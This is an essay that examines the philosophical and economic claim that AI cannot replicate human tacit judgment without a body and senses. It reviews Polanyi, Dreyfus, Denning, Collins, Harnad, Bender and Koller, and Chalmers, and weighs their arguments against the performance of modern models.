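# The claim that AI cannot replicate human tacit judgment without a human body and senses

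## What the claim says and what would count as replicating judgment

The claim holds that people use a living body, several senses and feelings to judge what things are worth, and that an artificial intelligence without these can never replicate this tacit judgment. Philosophers, computer scientists, economists and religious leaders have defended versions of it. Opponents reply that a machine can learn these judgments from what people write, rate, buy and choose. How much of a decision people can sensibly hand to a machine depends in part on who is right.

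The claim joins two ideas with separate histories. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy in the mid-twentieth century. Three economists who write about AI took the relevant sense of "judgment" from decision theory.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an introduction on the education site infed.org, quotes the usual starting point from Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's example was that most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd of thousands, but hardly anyone can explain how.

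Polanyi also explained why people cannot put all of their tacit knowledge into words. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he argued that a person who knows something tacitly attends from a set of clues to the whole that they make up, with only a "subsidiary" awareness of the clues and a "focal" awareness of the whole. Some of the clues lie inside the body. For example, someone looking at an object relies on small contractions of the eye muscles without noticing them. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, illustrates this structure with Helen Marshall's portrait of the civil rights campaigner Ida B. Wells, which is composed of photographs of other women and pamphlets. Viewers see Wells when they take in the whole, but lose sight of her when they study one of the photographs. Lowney concludes that nobody can list all the clues behind a skill, because anyone who turns to inspect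 them is by then relying on other clues.

This explains why an expert cannot dictate a skill to a programmer, but a machine might still learn the skill another way. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, point out that people struggle to explain how they recognise a face, yet machines have learned to do it by finding which patterns in images go with which names. Anyone who thinks machines cannot replicate tacit judgment therefore needs a further reason. The usual one is that such judgment depends on having a body, and on Lowney's reading, Polanyi himself thought tacit knowledge originates in the body.

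### Judgment as working out payoffs

Judgment here means deciding how good or bad an outcome would be, as distinct from predicting whether it will happen. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers almost any considered opinion. Agrawal and colleagues separated judgment from prediction because they wanted to know which human work becomes more valuable as AI lowers the price of prediction.

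They begin with the textbook model of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks an action x from a set X. What follows depends also on the state of the world, θ, which the decision-maker does not know. A signal s, such as a weather forecast or a medical scan, yields a probability distribution over the possible states, F(θ | s). The payoff, or utility, u(x, θ) is a number for how much it is worth to this particular person to have taken action x when the state turns out to be θ. The best action is the x that gives the highest average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability:

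max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Textbooks take the function u as given. Agrawal and colleagues ask how anybody comes to know it, and they call the process of finding out "judgment". In one of their examples, a bank has to decide whether to approve a credit card payment. Software can estimate the probability of fraud, but someone at the bank still has to decide how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying out on a stolen card. In another, software might report that a mass on a liver scan has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to take a biopsy also depends on the value of a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of those cases. An earlier sketch of the idea, Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), explicitly includes the patient's feelings. The doctor suggests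 a treatment based on the patient's age, lifestyle and family, then asks how the patient feels about the risks and side effects.

In 2018 the three economists assumed that machines could not do this part of the work. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* says that finding the payoffs takes a human who understands the situation and "is not a prediction problem". *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls judgment "uniquely human as no machine can form those payoffs". It also describes judgment as what people exercise when nobody can write the objective down as code, and includes intuition and analogy in it. This brings judgment close to Polanyi's tacit knowledge.

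A third paper, *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018), adds that a payoff "can only be learned through experiencing a state". In its model, the decision-maker chooses in each period between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky action whose payoff varies with the state. An AI announces the state. The decision-maker can learn what the risky action is worth in a state only when that state comes up, with probability λ each time, and then remembers it.

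In this model, "experience" means only having been in a situation and found out what the action was worth. A bank can gain that kind of experience with fraud, much as a person can with rain. The equations don't refer to a body, so the economists' work gives the embodiment argument a definition but little support.

### The umbrella

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, use the choice of whether to take an umbrella as a toy case of a decision that turns on prediction and does not require any theory of what causes rain. The same choice shows what a prediction leaves out. Suppose that for one person, Ana, the payoffs are these:

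| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | 10 | 0 |
| Carry it | 8 | 8 |

The forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella behind is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 to Ana and carrying it is worth 8, so she carries it. Ben has the same payoffs except that carrying is worth 6 to him, so he leaves it behind.

Ana and Ben have the same forecast, which is the prediction. Their ratings of carrying an umbrella, 8 for Ana and 6 for Ben, are judgment. On a scale from getting soaked (0) to a dry walk with free hands (10), Ana's 8 means that carrying an umbrella is a fifth as bad as getting soaked, and Ben's 6 means that it is two fifths as bad. Those fractions depend partly on how tiresome an umbrella is and partly on how being wet feels, which involves the body.

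If carrying is worth c, a person should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds (10 − c)/10, which is 20% for Ana and 40% for Ben. They act differently only when the forecast falls between those two figures. With a perfect forecast they would always act the same way, and we could predict their choices without the numbers, knowing only that each prefers dry to burdened and burdened to soaked. A stranger could also work out Ana's threshold by watching her on enough mornings, and the case for learning judgment from its traces starts from that possibility.

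In a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a host raised a harder umbrella case. He imagined a system that infers rain when it sees a street full of umbrellas, and so makes a mistake during the Hong Kong protests, when demonstrators carried them as a symbol. The host suggested that a person's grasp of the new context might count as taste or judgment. Goldfarb classed the mistake as a failure of prediction. Judgment, in his usage, would be deciding whether the mistake is serious enough to be worth preventing. On this definition, much of what people ordinarily call good judgment, such as noticing that the situation has changed, counts as prediction.

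### Whether the economists have changed their view

Agrawal and colleagues have kept their definition of judgment, but at least one of them no longer assumes that machines cannot exercise it. They began to qualify that assumption in 2018. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* allows in a footnote that machines may over time learn to predict the utility function by observing human decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* describes in its conclusion how this could happen. When a person overrules a machine because of some hidden cost, the intervention becomes data, and after enough interventions the machine can infer when that cost arises. Agrawal and colleagues expected rare events and privacy to keep some of the data out of reach, and they noted that workers have a motive to sabotage the training of their own replacements, but none of these obstacles arises from a machine's lack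 of a body.

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* still carried the footnote "we assume that only humans can do judgment" when it came out as a book chapter in 2019. A discussant, Prat (2019), was more categorical in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, writing that judgment is a different kind of problem that "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". Prat's example was university admissions, where past records can forecast an applicant's grades, but nobody knows quite how admitting people with high grades serves a university's long-term purposes.

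In the podcast interview, Goldfarb said that "in principle, with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment". He credited the idea to Prat's comment, but in the printed version Prat argues nearly the opposite. Goldfarb cautioned that there may never be enough data, that tastes change, and that nobody can observe what would have happened under the choice not made. One of the hosts objected that humans have that problem too, and Goldfarb agreed. He still saw people as the source of the payoffs, because a machine that exists to help humans has to find out from them what they want.

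His co-authors have not clearly adopted his view. According to the summary of Euchner and Agrawal (2025) in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal still holds that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. The group's joint work from the same year is less clear. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) say that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgment remain scarce. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they separate "payoff judgment", knowing which action to take in a given state, from "opportunity judgment", spotting a chance to start or improve something, and write that generative AI "provides aspects of both types of judgment". This might mean the tool itself supplies some of the judgment, though the wording is imprecise. Gans's new textbook, which Kasy (2026) discusses in *Review Microeconomics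 of AI*, keeps human decision-makers at the centre throughout.

### The argument in premises

No single author states the argument in exactly this form, but most versions of it fit the following outline.

1. To judge what an outcome is worth, people draw on knowledge that they cannot fully put into words.
2. They acquire that knowledge through a living body, several senses and felt states, and they need these in order to use it.
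3. AI systems have no such body, senses or feelings. They have records of what people have said, made, measured and chosen.
4. No quantity of such records contains what the body supplies, or allows a machine to reconstruct it.
5. Therefore AI cannot replicate human judgment.

Writers differ mostly over what the second premise should emphasise. Some, including the computer scientist Peter Denning and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, stress embodiment, or having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Some writers require a living body, which would rule out a robot however good its sensors. Others stress grounding, the connection between symbols, such as words, and the things they stand for. They worry that a system which has encountered "wet" only alongside other words has not connected the word to wetness itself. A third group stresses feeling, including interoception, the sensing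 of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, hunger or pain, and somatic markers, bodily feelings that are learned from past outcomes and steer later choices.

The second premise also conflates acquiring the knowledge with using it. A cook may have needed to taste food to learn what too much salt is like, but may still spot an oversalted recipe years later by reading it, even when a cold has dulled their sense of taste.

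The third premise has become harder to apply as the technology has changed. It fits language models well, because these are neural networks that developers train mainly to predict text. Multimodal models also take in images, sound or other signals. Part of the dispute between the two sides is whether a camera feed counts as a sense or only as another kind of record.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Its defenders can point to hidden bodily states, such as hunger, that affect a judgment but are missing from the data a model receives. The reply is that the data may contain something that correlates with the hidden state. Hunger, for example, correlates with the time since lunch, and the data may well include the time of lunch. If the correlation is close, a model can manage without data on the state itself. If nothing in the data tracks the state, the model will keep making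 errors however much data it gets, as will a friend who cannot see the hunger either.

### Three senses of "replicate"

The conclusion is ambiguous, because a machine might replicate a judgment in any of three senses.

*Predicting* a judgment means forecasting what a person will decide. A program that has worked out Ana's 20% threshold can predict when she will use an umbrella, however it found the figure. *Performing* means doing the skilled task as well as people do it, by any method. A self-driving car performs if it gets its passengers through traffic as safely as a good driver would, even if it brakes when no human would. *Undergoing* means having the experience behind the judgment, which for Ana includes feeling cold water run down inside her collar.

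Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. Ana's sister may predict her perfectly without feeling any of the damp. A system that outperforms doctors at diagnosis will predict their diagnoses imperfectly, since perfect predictions would reproduce their mistakes. Predicting or performing well also does not by itself establish that a system undergoes anything. The premise that machines lack feeling therefore supports a conclusion about undergoing quite directly, but a conclusion about predicting or performing also requires the fourth premise.

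The word "cannot" is ambiguous too. It may mean "never, in principle" or "not with present methods". Agrawal and colleagues qualified their strongest statements in 2018 with "at the moment" and "at present", so their claim was about present methods, and such claims can become outdated quickly. Goldfarb told the podcast that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. Prat's remark reads more like a claim of principle. A single system that replicated human tacit judgment without a human body and senses would refute "never", but a poor result from this year's models does little to establish it. A defender of "never" has to argue that what AI lacks could not be in any record, or that only living tissue could supply it.

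A test of predicting or performing also needs a standard of success, which should be based on how well people agree rather than on perfect agreement. People disagree about how pleasant a smell is, and the same person will often give a different answer a month later. The human ceiling is the level of agreement between people, or between one person's answers on two occasions, and it limits how well any model can score. If Ana repeats only 80% of her answers on a retest, a model that matches 80% of her first answers predicts them about as well as her retest does. The limit is approximate because averaging removes individual quirks, so a model that captures the average opinion of a large group can agree with one member more closely than a second member does. A raw score of 0.7 therefore means little until someone has measured how well people do on the same task.

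## The argument from bodily skill

Defenders of the fourth premise, that no record can hold what the body supplies, often begin with physical skills such as riding a bicycle or playing the violin. People learn these by practice, and the knowledge seems to be in the muscles and nerves, where no programmer can access it.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave this argument its classic form in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that skilled people do not work from rules, against researchers who hoped to produce intelligence by giving a digital computer facts and rules for handling them. Learner drivers follow rules at first, slowly and awkwardly, until the body takes over. Dreyfus saw no evidence for the researchers' usual assumption that the rules keep running unconsciously. People move their hands without doing the geometry a physicist could use to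 describe the movement. Someone who waves an arm at random, touches something and finds this satisfying can simply do the same again, and Dreyfus supposed that skills build up in this way.

Dreyfus credited the body with three abilities that he thought digital programs lacked. First, it anticipates what is coming in a partly indefinite way, as a listener anticipates the next beat in a rhythm. Second, this anticipation takes in the whole situation and determines what the details mean, so a person who expects water and sips milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment. The third ability is transfer between senses and limbs, which lets people recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or eye. Dreyfus argued that a computer had to start from definite details and assemble the whole from them.

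Dreyfus's argument about relevance bears more directly on judgment. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a man betting on a horse race reads that a jockey's mother died yesterday and so bets against what past results suggest. A computer with a large store of facts would have to check each one for its bearing on the race, including the news that the jockey's second cousin is now a dogcatcher in another city, and it would never finish. If it ignored whole classes of facts to save time, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. The gambler notices the relevant fact without searching, because he wants to win and has some sense of what grief does to people. Dreyfus traced this ability to human needs, and ultimately to bodily ones, because needs give people their sense of what they are trying to do.

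Dreyfus thought the obvious remedy, giving the machine a utility function (a list of objectives with priorities), misdescribed people, who often do not know what would meet a need until something meets it. A man who falls in love, for example, comes to need a particular woman. He did not need her before they met, but afterwards he sees his earlier life as having lacked her. If Dreyfus is right, nobody has a complete set of payoffs for an observer to discover, because people partly settle what things are worth to them by living through them. This goes further than the claim by Agrawal and colleagues that a payoff can only be learned through experience, since in their model the payoff exists before anyone learns it.

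Much of this is persuasive as a description of people. The lover's case makes some payoffs hard to forecast, but it does so for everyone, including the man himself, so it limits human judgment too and puts machines at no special disadvantage. Dreyfus's forecasts about machines have fared worse. He wrote of a machine for taking dictation that "no one knows how to begin to make such a versatile device", and phones now do it routinely. He had assumed that a digital computer must work on explicit facts by explicit rules. But he saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being.

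In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished neural networks, which model the brain, from programs that manipulate symbols, and were much more hopeful about the networks. But they argued that any set of examples allows many generalisations, and that a network would settle on the human one only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a similar body. Because this argument does not depend on rules, the success of machine learning does not by itself refute it. If they are right, networks without bodies will generalise in ways people find strange.

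### Fjelland's revival of the argument

Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, set out to defend Dreyfus after neural networks had become the main approach to AI. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at Go, a game whose experts sometimes can say only that a position has "good shape". Fjelland accepted that this showed computers can handle tacit knowledge. But he regarded Go as part of an idealised world, like that of mathematical physics, and held that computers are absent from the world people live in because they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act.

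Fjelland argues that this absence prevents computers from learning about causes. A correlation is symmetrical, so it cannot show which of two things produces the other. To find out, someone has to change one and watch what happens. He gives examples of systems that relied on misleading correlations. A team at the University of Washington trained a network to tell wolves from huskies, and it reached 90% accuracy by detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. Google's system for tracking influenza from web searches was partly detecting winter, and in 2013 it reported twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did.

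Both failures were real, but they show only that these two systems learned from poor data. Fjelland's example of good causal reasoning is John Snow, the London physician who sealed a water pump during the cholera epidemic of around 1850. Somebody had to intervene to show that foul water spreads cholera, but Fjelland's readers can learn this from the page without sealing a pump themselves. A defender of the claim might answer that readers follow the story only because they have drunk water and been ill, but that reply shifts the argument from acting in the world to grounding.

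Fjelland also uses a thought experiment from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats a stream of patients who have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of being watched, and all of them get worse. Then we learn that his office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners. Fjelland concludes that understanding people requires putting ourselves in their position, which only a being in the world can do. But a single fact about where the patients are, which Roszak conveys in a sentence, changes our understanding of them. The example shows that context matters greatly, but not that it can only come through a body.

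Fjelland's direct test of a machine is badly out of date. He chatted with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot that relied on hand-written response patterns. It called his question about shaking hands dumb and then could not explain why. Today's language models answer such questions easily.

Jobst Landgrebe, who develops AI software, and the philosopher Barry Smith use mathematics to reach a similar conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. If they are right, engineers cannot copy a person. The argument is weaker against a machine that does a person's task by other means, as AlphaGo did when it beat Lee Sedol at Go without simulating his brain.

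### Denning's representation problem

Peter Denning, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual memory, makes a book-length version of the argument in *Turing's Mistake* (2027). The mistake in the title is Alan Turing's 1950 assumption that intelligence can exist without a body and so can emerge in software. The publisher's account of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, sets out Denning's reasoning.

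Denning lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he thinks "elude machine learning": common sense, daily interactions with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. He attributes this to what he calls the representation problem. A computer can operate only on data and instructions in a physical form it can recognise and process. All we know about how people hold tacit knowledge, he says, is that it is embodied, and we have "no idea what we might observe and measure" in the body to reveal it. He concludes that nobody can encode it or communicate it to a machine. Language models have only words, which are symbols for meanings and not the meanings themselves.

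Denning's evidence on common sense is Cyc, a database that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Lenat wanted to write down the ordinary facts that everyone knows and that expert systems, the rule-based programs of the time, kept getting wrong. After 40 years of human effort, Cyc held 25 million entries, but these still did not give those programs enough common sense to become experts. Denning concludes that much of what makes someone an expert cannot be stated as propositions.

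Denning's example of performance is a virtuoso violinist who can play beautifully but cannot describe to a pupil how to do it. A machine can store a description of the outcome, or "know what", but he says we do not know how to encode the "know how". He adds that even a robot that could imitate skilled players would have no biological body, so it could not grasp how musicians feel while playing or audiences feel while listening.

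The violinist example appears in two separate arguments, one about encoding the know-how needed to perform and one about what the musician feels. Someone could accept that a robot will never feel the music and still expect it to play well.

Denning and Scot Rousse applied the same reasoning to language models in a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Language models learn from what people have written, and people cannot write about their tacit knowledge because they are generally unaware of it. Denning and Rousse therefore consider it unlikely that the models can infer this knowledge. They write that performance skill can be demonstrated but "not decomposed to bits".

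### From "people cannot state it" to "machines cannot acquire it"

The inference that machines cannot learn what people cannot put into words is common well beyond philosophy. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, reports broad agreement that most knowledge is tacit and that nobody can trivially "algorithmise" it, since it has no verbal or mathematical expression. Kurt Fenstermacher challenged this inference in 2005. He argues in his abstract, reproduced in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, that people's inability to put some knowledge into words does not imply that it has no formal representation.

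The inference also requires that knowledge can enter a machine only as statements. That was true of Cyc, which is good evidence that writing facts down by hand does not produce common sense. But it is much weaker evidence about what a system that learns from examples can do.

Denning's example of the violinist also counts against the extra premise. Violinists cannot describe their skill, but they pass it on by playing for pupils and correcting their attempts. So a learner can acquire unstated knowledge from demonstration and feedback, and microphones and motion sensors can record a demonstration. Denning could reply that the pupil succeeds because pupil and teacher have the same kind of body. This is a better argument, but it is no longer about encoding. It would have to show that a learner with a different body, or none, cannot extract the skill from the same demonstrations.

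A text can contain knowledge of a skill by describing the skill or by being a product of it. The column's claim that written text leaves out tacit knowledge conflates the two. Few fluent speakers can state the rules behind their choice of words, but every sentence they write is an example of that choice. Dreyfus suggested that language is a skill people use in a "nonrulelike way", comparable to handling a tool. If so, language models have learned to perform one of his own examples from its products. Likewise, a violin recording doesn't describe bowing, though the bowing shaped every note. Whether enough of a skill survives in its products depends on the skill. The recording reveals more about the player's timing than about the pressure of the chin on the instrument.

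### Lowney's reply and what Denning can answer

Lowney argues that neural networks learn in much the way Polanyi said people do. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which combines the signals it receives and sends on a result. During training, the network produces an answer and the training program measures the error. A procedure called backpropagation works back through the layers, adjusting the strength of each connection to reduce the error. After many examples, the network gives good answers without anyone having stated a rule for the task. Lowney compares this to a martial arts student who follows instructions for months before getting the power of the hips into a punch.

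He also sees a similarity in structure. A network combines many inputs into one output with a meaning that no single input has, much as Polanyi's knower combines clues. In both cases, anyone who inspects the parts has trouble saying what each contributes. Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, calls the recent advance of AI a "strong validation" of Polanyi's insights. If that is right, Polanyi's work does not support the sceptics who cite him against machine learning.

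The likeness is fairly loose. An engineer can print out every connection strength in a network without changing how it works, whereas on Polanyi's account a clue stops working as a clue once a person examines it. But the reply to Denning depends only on the fact that networks learn skills from examples without stated rules.

Lowney largely grants that machines can perform tasks that call for tacit judgment, but he does not think networks are the equals of people. In his view, they model tacit knowing but do not "dwell in" their clues as a living creature dwells in its body. He doubts that current systems such as Siri or Claude experience anything, though he leaves open that a future machine with the right bodily functions, social life and autonomy might become conscious.

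Denning accepts part of this reply. According to his publisher, he expects artificial neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge, as inaccessible to people as human tacit knowledge is to machines. He therefore warns that if machines cannot understand what people leave unsaid, it may be impossible to align them reliably with human intentions.

If tacit knowledge can develop inside a digital network, as Denning concedes, then being tacit does not keep knowledge out of machines, and he can no longer defend the strong form of the representation problem. He can still hold that human tacit knowledge is different because it depends on a human body. But that difference matters for prediction and performance only if it affects what the machine does, so Denning needs cases in which a machine with plenty of good examples still goes wrong because it lacks a body. His admission that how people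 host tacit knowledge is "largely a mystery" does not help him, because if we do not know what hosts it in people, we have little basis for saying that nothing else could.

He gives a better answer in the Communications of the ACM column, where he points out that many people live in circumstances where they cannot express themselves, so their knowledge never reaches the texts. A model trained on those texts may misjudge what such people value. This is a serious limit, but it comes from gaps in the record, and giving the model a body would not supply the missing knowledge.

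### Collins: the barrier is social

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has been as sceptical as Dreyfus about machines matching people, but he thinks emphasising the body is a mistake. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Lowney summarises. *Relational* tacit knowledge passes from experts to apprentices as they work together, and further inquiry could in principle make it explicit. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is the body's ability to perform a skill. Collins regards this as a physical process that people find hard to describe only because of their own limitations. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in it. Collins sees only this last kind as a barrier that nobody yet knows how to overcome.

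Collins (2008), in *The New Orthodoxy*, argued that bodily skill is no barrier to AI. He was answering Dreyfus (2007), who observed in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that cyclists risk falling off if they start attending to how they balance. Collins agreed, but said this was a fact about human cyclists. Engineers have built machines that balance a bicycle, using (as far as he knew) gyroscopes and feedback. He added that even people could ride by consciously following rules if they had more time. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that a rider could work from instructions, as people do when assembling flat-pack furniture.

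Riding in traffic is different because it depends on social conventions, which vary between China and America. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had drawn the general distinction in an earlier book. People can copy a *mimeomorphic* action, such as keying in a given telephone number, just by reproducing the visible behaviour. A *polimorphic* action calls for different behaviour in different circumstances, and only someone who understands the society can tell which behaviour fits. Greeting is polimorphic, because greeting everyone identically every time soon stops counting as greeting and seems sarcastic or mad. The same behaviour can also amount to different actions, since a signature may pay a bill, finish a love letter or surrender a country.

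Collins thought that people acquire this understanding mainly through language, and that an individual needs very little body to do so. He accepted that the human body shapes human language as a whole, but held that a person with a very unusual body can learn the same language as everyone else if they have enough of a brain, hearing and voice, or equivalents, to converse. He cited tests in which colour-blind people, who had spent their lives among others talking about colour, answered questions so well that judges could not tell them from people with normal colour vision. A sociologist with long experience among gravitational wave physicists also passed as one when questioned by physicists. Dreyfus and other scholars have disputed what these tests show. The tests do suggest that people can learn to make some expert judgments in words without the sense or practical skill that usually goes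 with them. But they do not settle what a machine could do, because everyone tested had a body of some kind and years of human company.

Collins proposed a test for machines in which a person and a program edit short passages written by a skilled judge. His example was a sentence about a spell-checker that catches "weerd processor" but misses "world processor". A human editor leaves both errors alone because the sentence is about them. Collins thought that a program could match a good editor across well-chosen passages only if it became embedded in society, and that no foreseeable machine could do this.

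Some of what Collins thought unforeseeable has since happened. Language models can edit that sentence correctly, the Communications of the ACM column accepts that some of them can pass the Turing test, and Lowney notes that cars now drive themselves through traffic. None of these systems grew up in a society as Collins had in mind. They learned social conventions at least partly from records of people following them.

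Collins has since moved his objection to the sources that the models learn from. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a 2014 study in which gravitational wave physicists explained why they had ignored a paper from the fringe of their field. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up in conversation, mostly spoken and within closed groups of experts. A model that draws on the published literature has no access to those conversations, so it may give such a paper more weight than any physicist would. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the failures of these models into 13 kinds, from lapses of reflexivity to simple technical mistakes, and likewise traces them mainly to sources of information.

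The physicists' example is a good case of expert judgment that the published record largely omits. But the model lacks the physicists' conversations, and they could record their meetings or let a model take part in them. Collins might answer that listening in doesn't make a model part of the group, whose members have reputations to lose and can change one another's minds. Even then, he would be requiring membership rather than a body. He wrote in 2008 that a machine embedded in society could master a specialist field's language "without much in the way of a body".

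## The argument from sensory grounding

Collins saw a social barrier, but other critics doubt that a machine can learn even ordinary language from words alone. They argue that words have meaning for people because people have seen, handled and tasted the things the words stand for, and that a system without that contact can only rearrange symbols.

### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out this worry in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) adds that the learner knows no other language. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to, such as a dog or a lemon.

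Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, which *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) also describes. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and follows a rule book for taking characters in and passing others out. To a Chinese speaker outside, the exchange is a perfect conversation. But that speaker supplies all of the meaning, so Harnad called the meaning "parasitic" on the speaker's knowledge. He asked how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own.

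Harnad's answer was that the system must be able to pick out the things its words refer to and deal with them. "Apple" is grounded for someone who can recognise apples and do the right things with them. Most words do not need to be grounded this way, because a learner who has enough grounded words can learn the rest from definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how large that starting vocabulary must be, and Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, puts it at around 1,000 words. He explains blind people's knowledge of colour in the same way. They understand what sighted people tell them about it because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience.

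In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) uses a dialogue with GPT-4 to argue that language models lack even a starting vocabulary of directly grounded words. He says a definition can convey meaning only to someone who already understands some words, so a model without that vocabulary cannot ground other words indirectly. In his view, the model's output means something to readers, as a dictionary does, because of the people who wrote the text behind it. He adds that understanding a sentence comes with a feeling, which the model does not have.

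Harnad admits that the performance of these models surprised him and that nobody fully understands it. He suspects that language in very large quantities has helpful regularities, partly because the form of sentences tends to mirror what they describe. So he does not claim that an ungrounded system must give bad answers. He also does not insist that grounding requires a human body. He is unsure how many senses or what kind of body it requires, and he would be ready to believe that a "radically different synthetic robot" meant what it said if it could match people in words and actions over a lifetime.

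### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller made a stronger claim, which does imply a limit on output. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, so understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. A model trained only on text sees many expressions but no intentions, and Bender and Koller argue that no number of expressions is enough to work out how the two are paired.

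They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt to build one went. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it repeats something B used to say in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well accept this. Finally a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not understand what she means and cannot help.

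Searle assumed that the person in the room would converse perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away, because people keep finding new things to say and it cannot memorise a reply to everything. To test this, they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The prediction has not held for later models. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. A network can do this without memorising replies, because it can learn patterns that also apply to sentences it has not seen.

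Defenders could answer that today's chatbots learn from more than form. Bender and Koller exempted systems that also train on photographs, or on text that people have labelled for meaning. They also conceded that computer code may contain some grounding, because programmers include tests that specify which output should follow from which input, though they thought a developer would have to equip the system to recognise and interpret these tests. But a recipe with a reader's comment that the sauce came out too sour also links quantities to a result. If this counts as partial grounding, then so does much ordinary writing, and the argument about pure form applies to hardly any text that developers use.

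Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. Many readers will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing to the octopus. Better models could not refute this version of the argument, but only because it no longer predicts that models will fail at anything.

### Chalmers on thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the grounding objection as a short argument. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, gives it two premises and a conclusion:

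1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers separates three things people associate with sensing: input from outside, rich sensory experience, and picture-like rather than digital representation. A language model's text input qualifies if any one of these is enough, but probably not if sensing requires experience. Multimodal models, some of which also control a body, have a better claim to having senses, although it is far from obvious that they experience anything either.

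Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise, by arguing that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never been able to sense or even to form mental images. The classic precedent is a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, in which a man comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he perceives nothing. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers grants that the example is imperfect, because the man has senses but isn't using them. He instead asks readers to imagine an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

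Chalmers reasons that if such a system is conceivable, it is possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He considers several theories that might rule it out, including that sensory representations partly make up every concept and that bodily processes partly make up all thinking. He finds a weak version of each theory plausible, but not a strong version. For example, the concept *red* may well have a sensory component, but there is little reason to think that *two* must have one.

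Conceivability is fairly weak evidence, and Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument. He also thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never come to think. But the second premise is that thought *requires* senses, so one possible exception is enough to refute it. Aquinas, whom empiricists like to quote on the senses, believed that angels think without them.

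Chalmers concedes limits that matter more for judgment. A pure thinker could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, and arguably not *walking* or *dancing* either. It also would not fully understand how to ride a bicycle. Its knowledge of the outside world would be mostly structural, covering which things stand in which relations. Language would help a good deal, because the thinker could then pick up *Obama* or *water* from other people's talk, as most of us pick up the names of people we have never met. But it would know *red* only as Mary does in the well-known thought experiment about a colour scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room.

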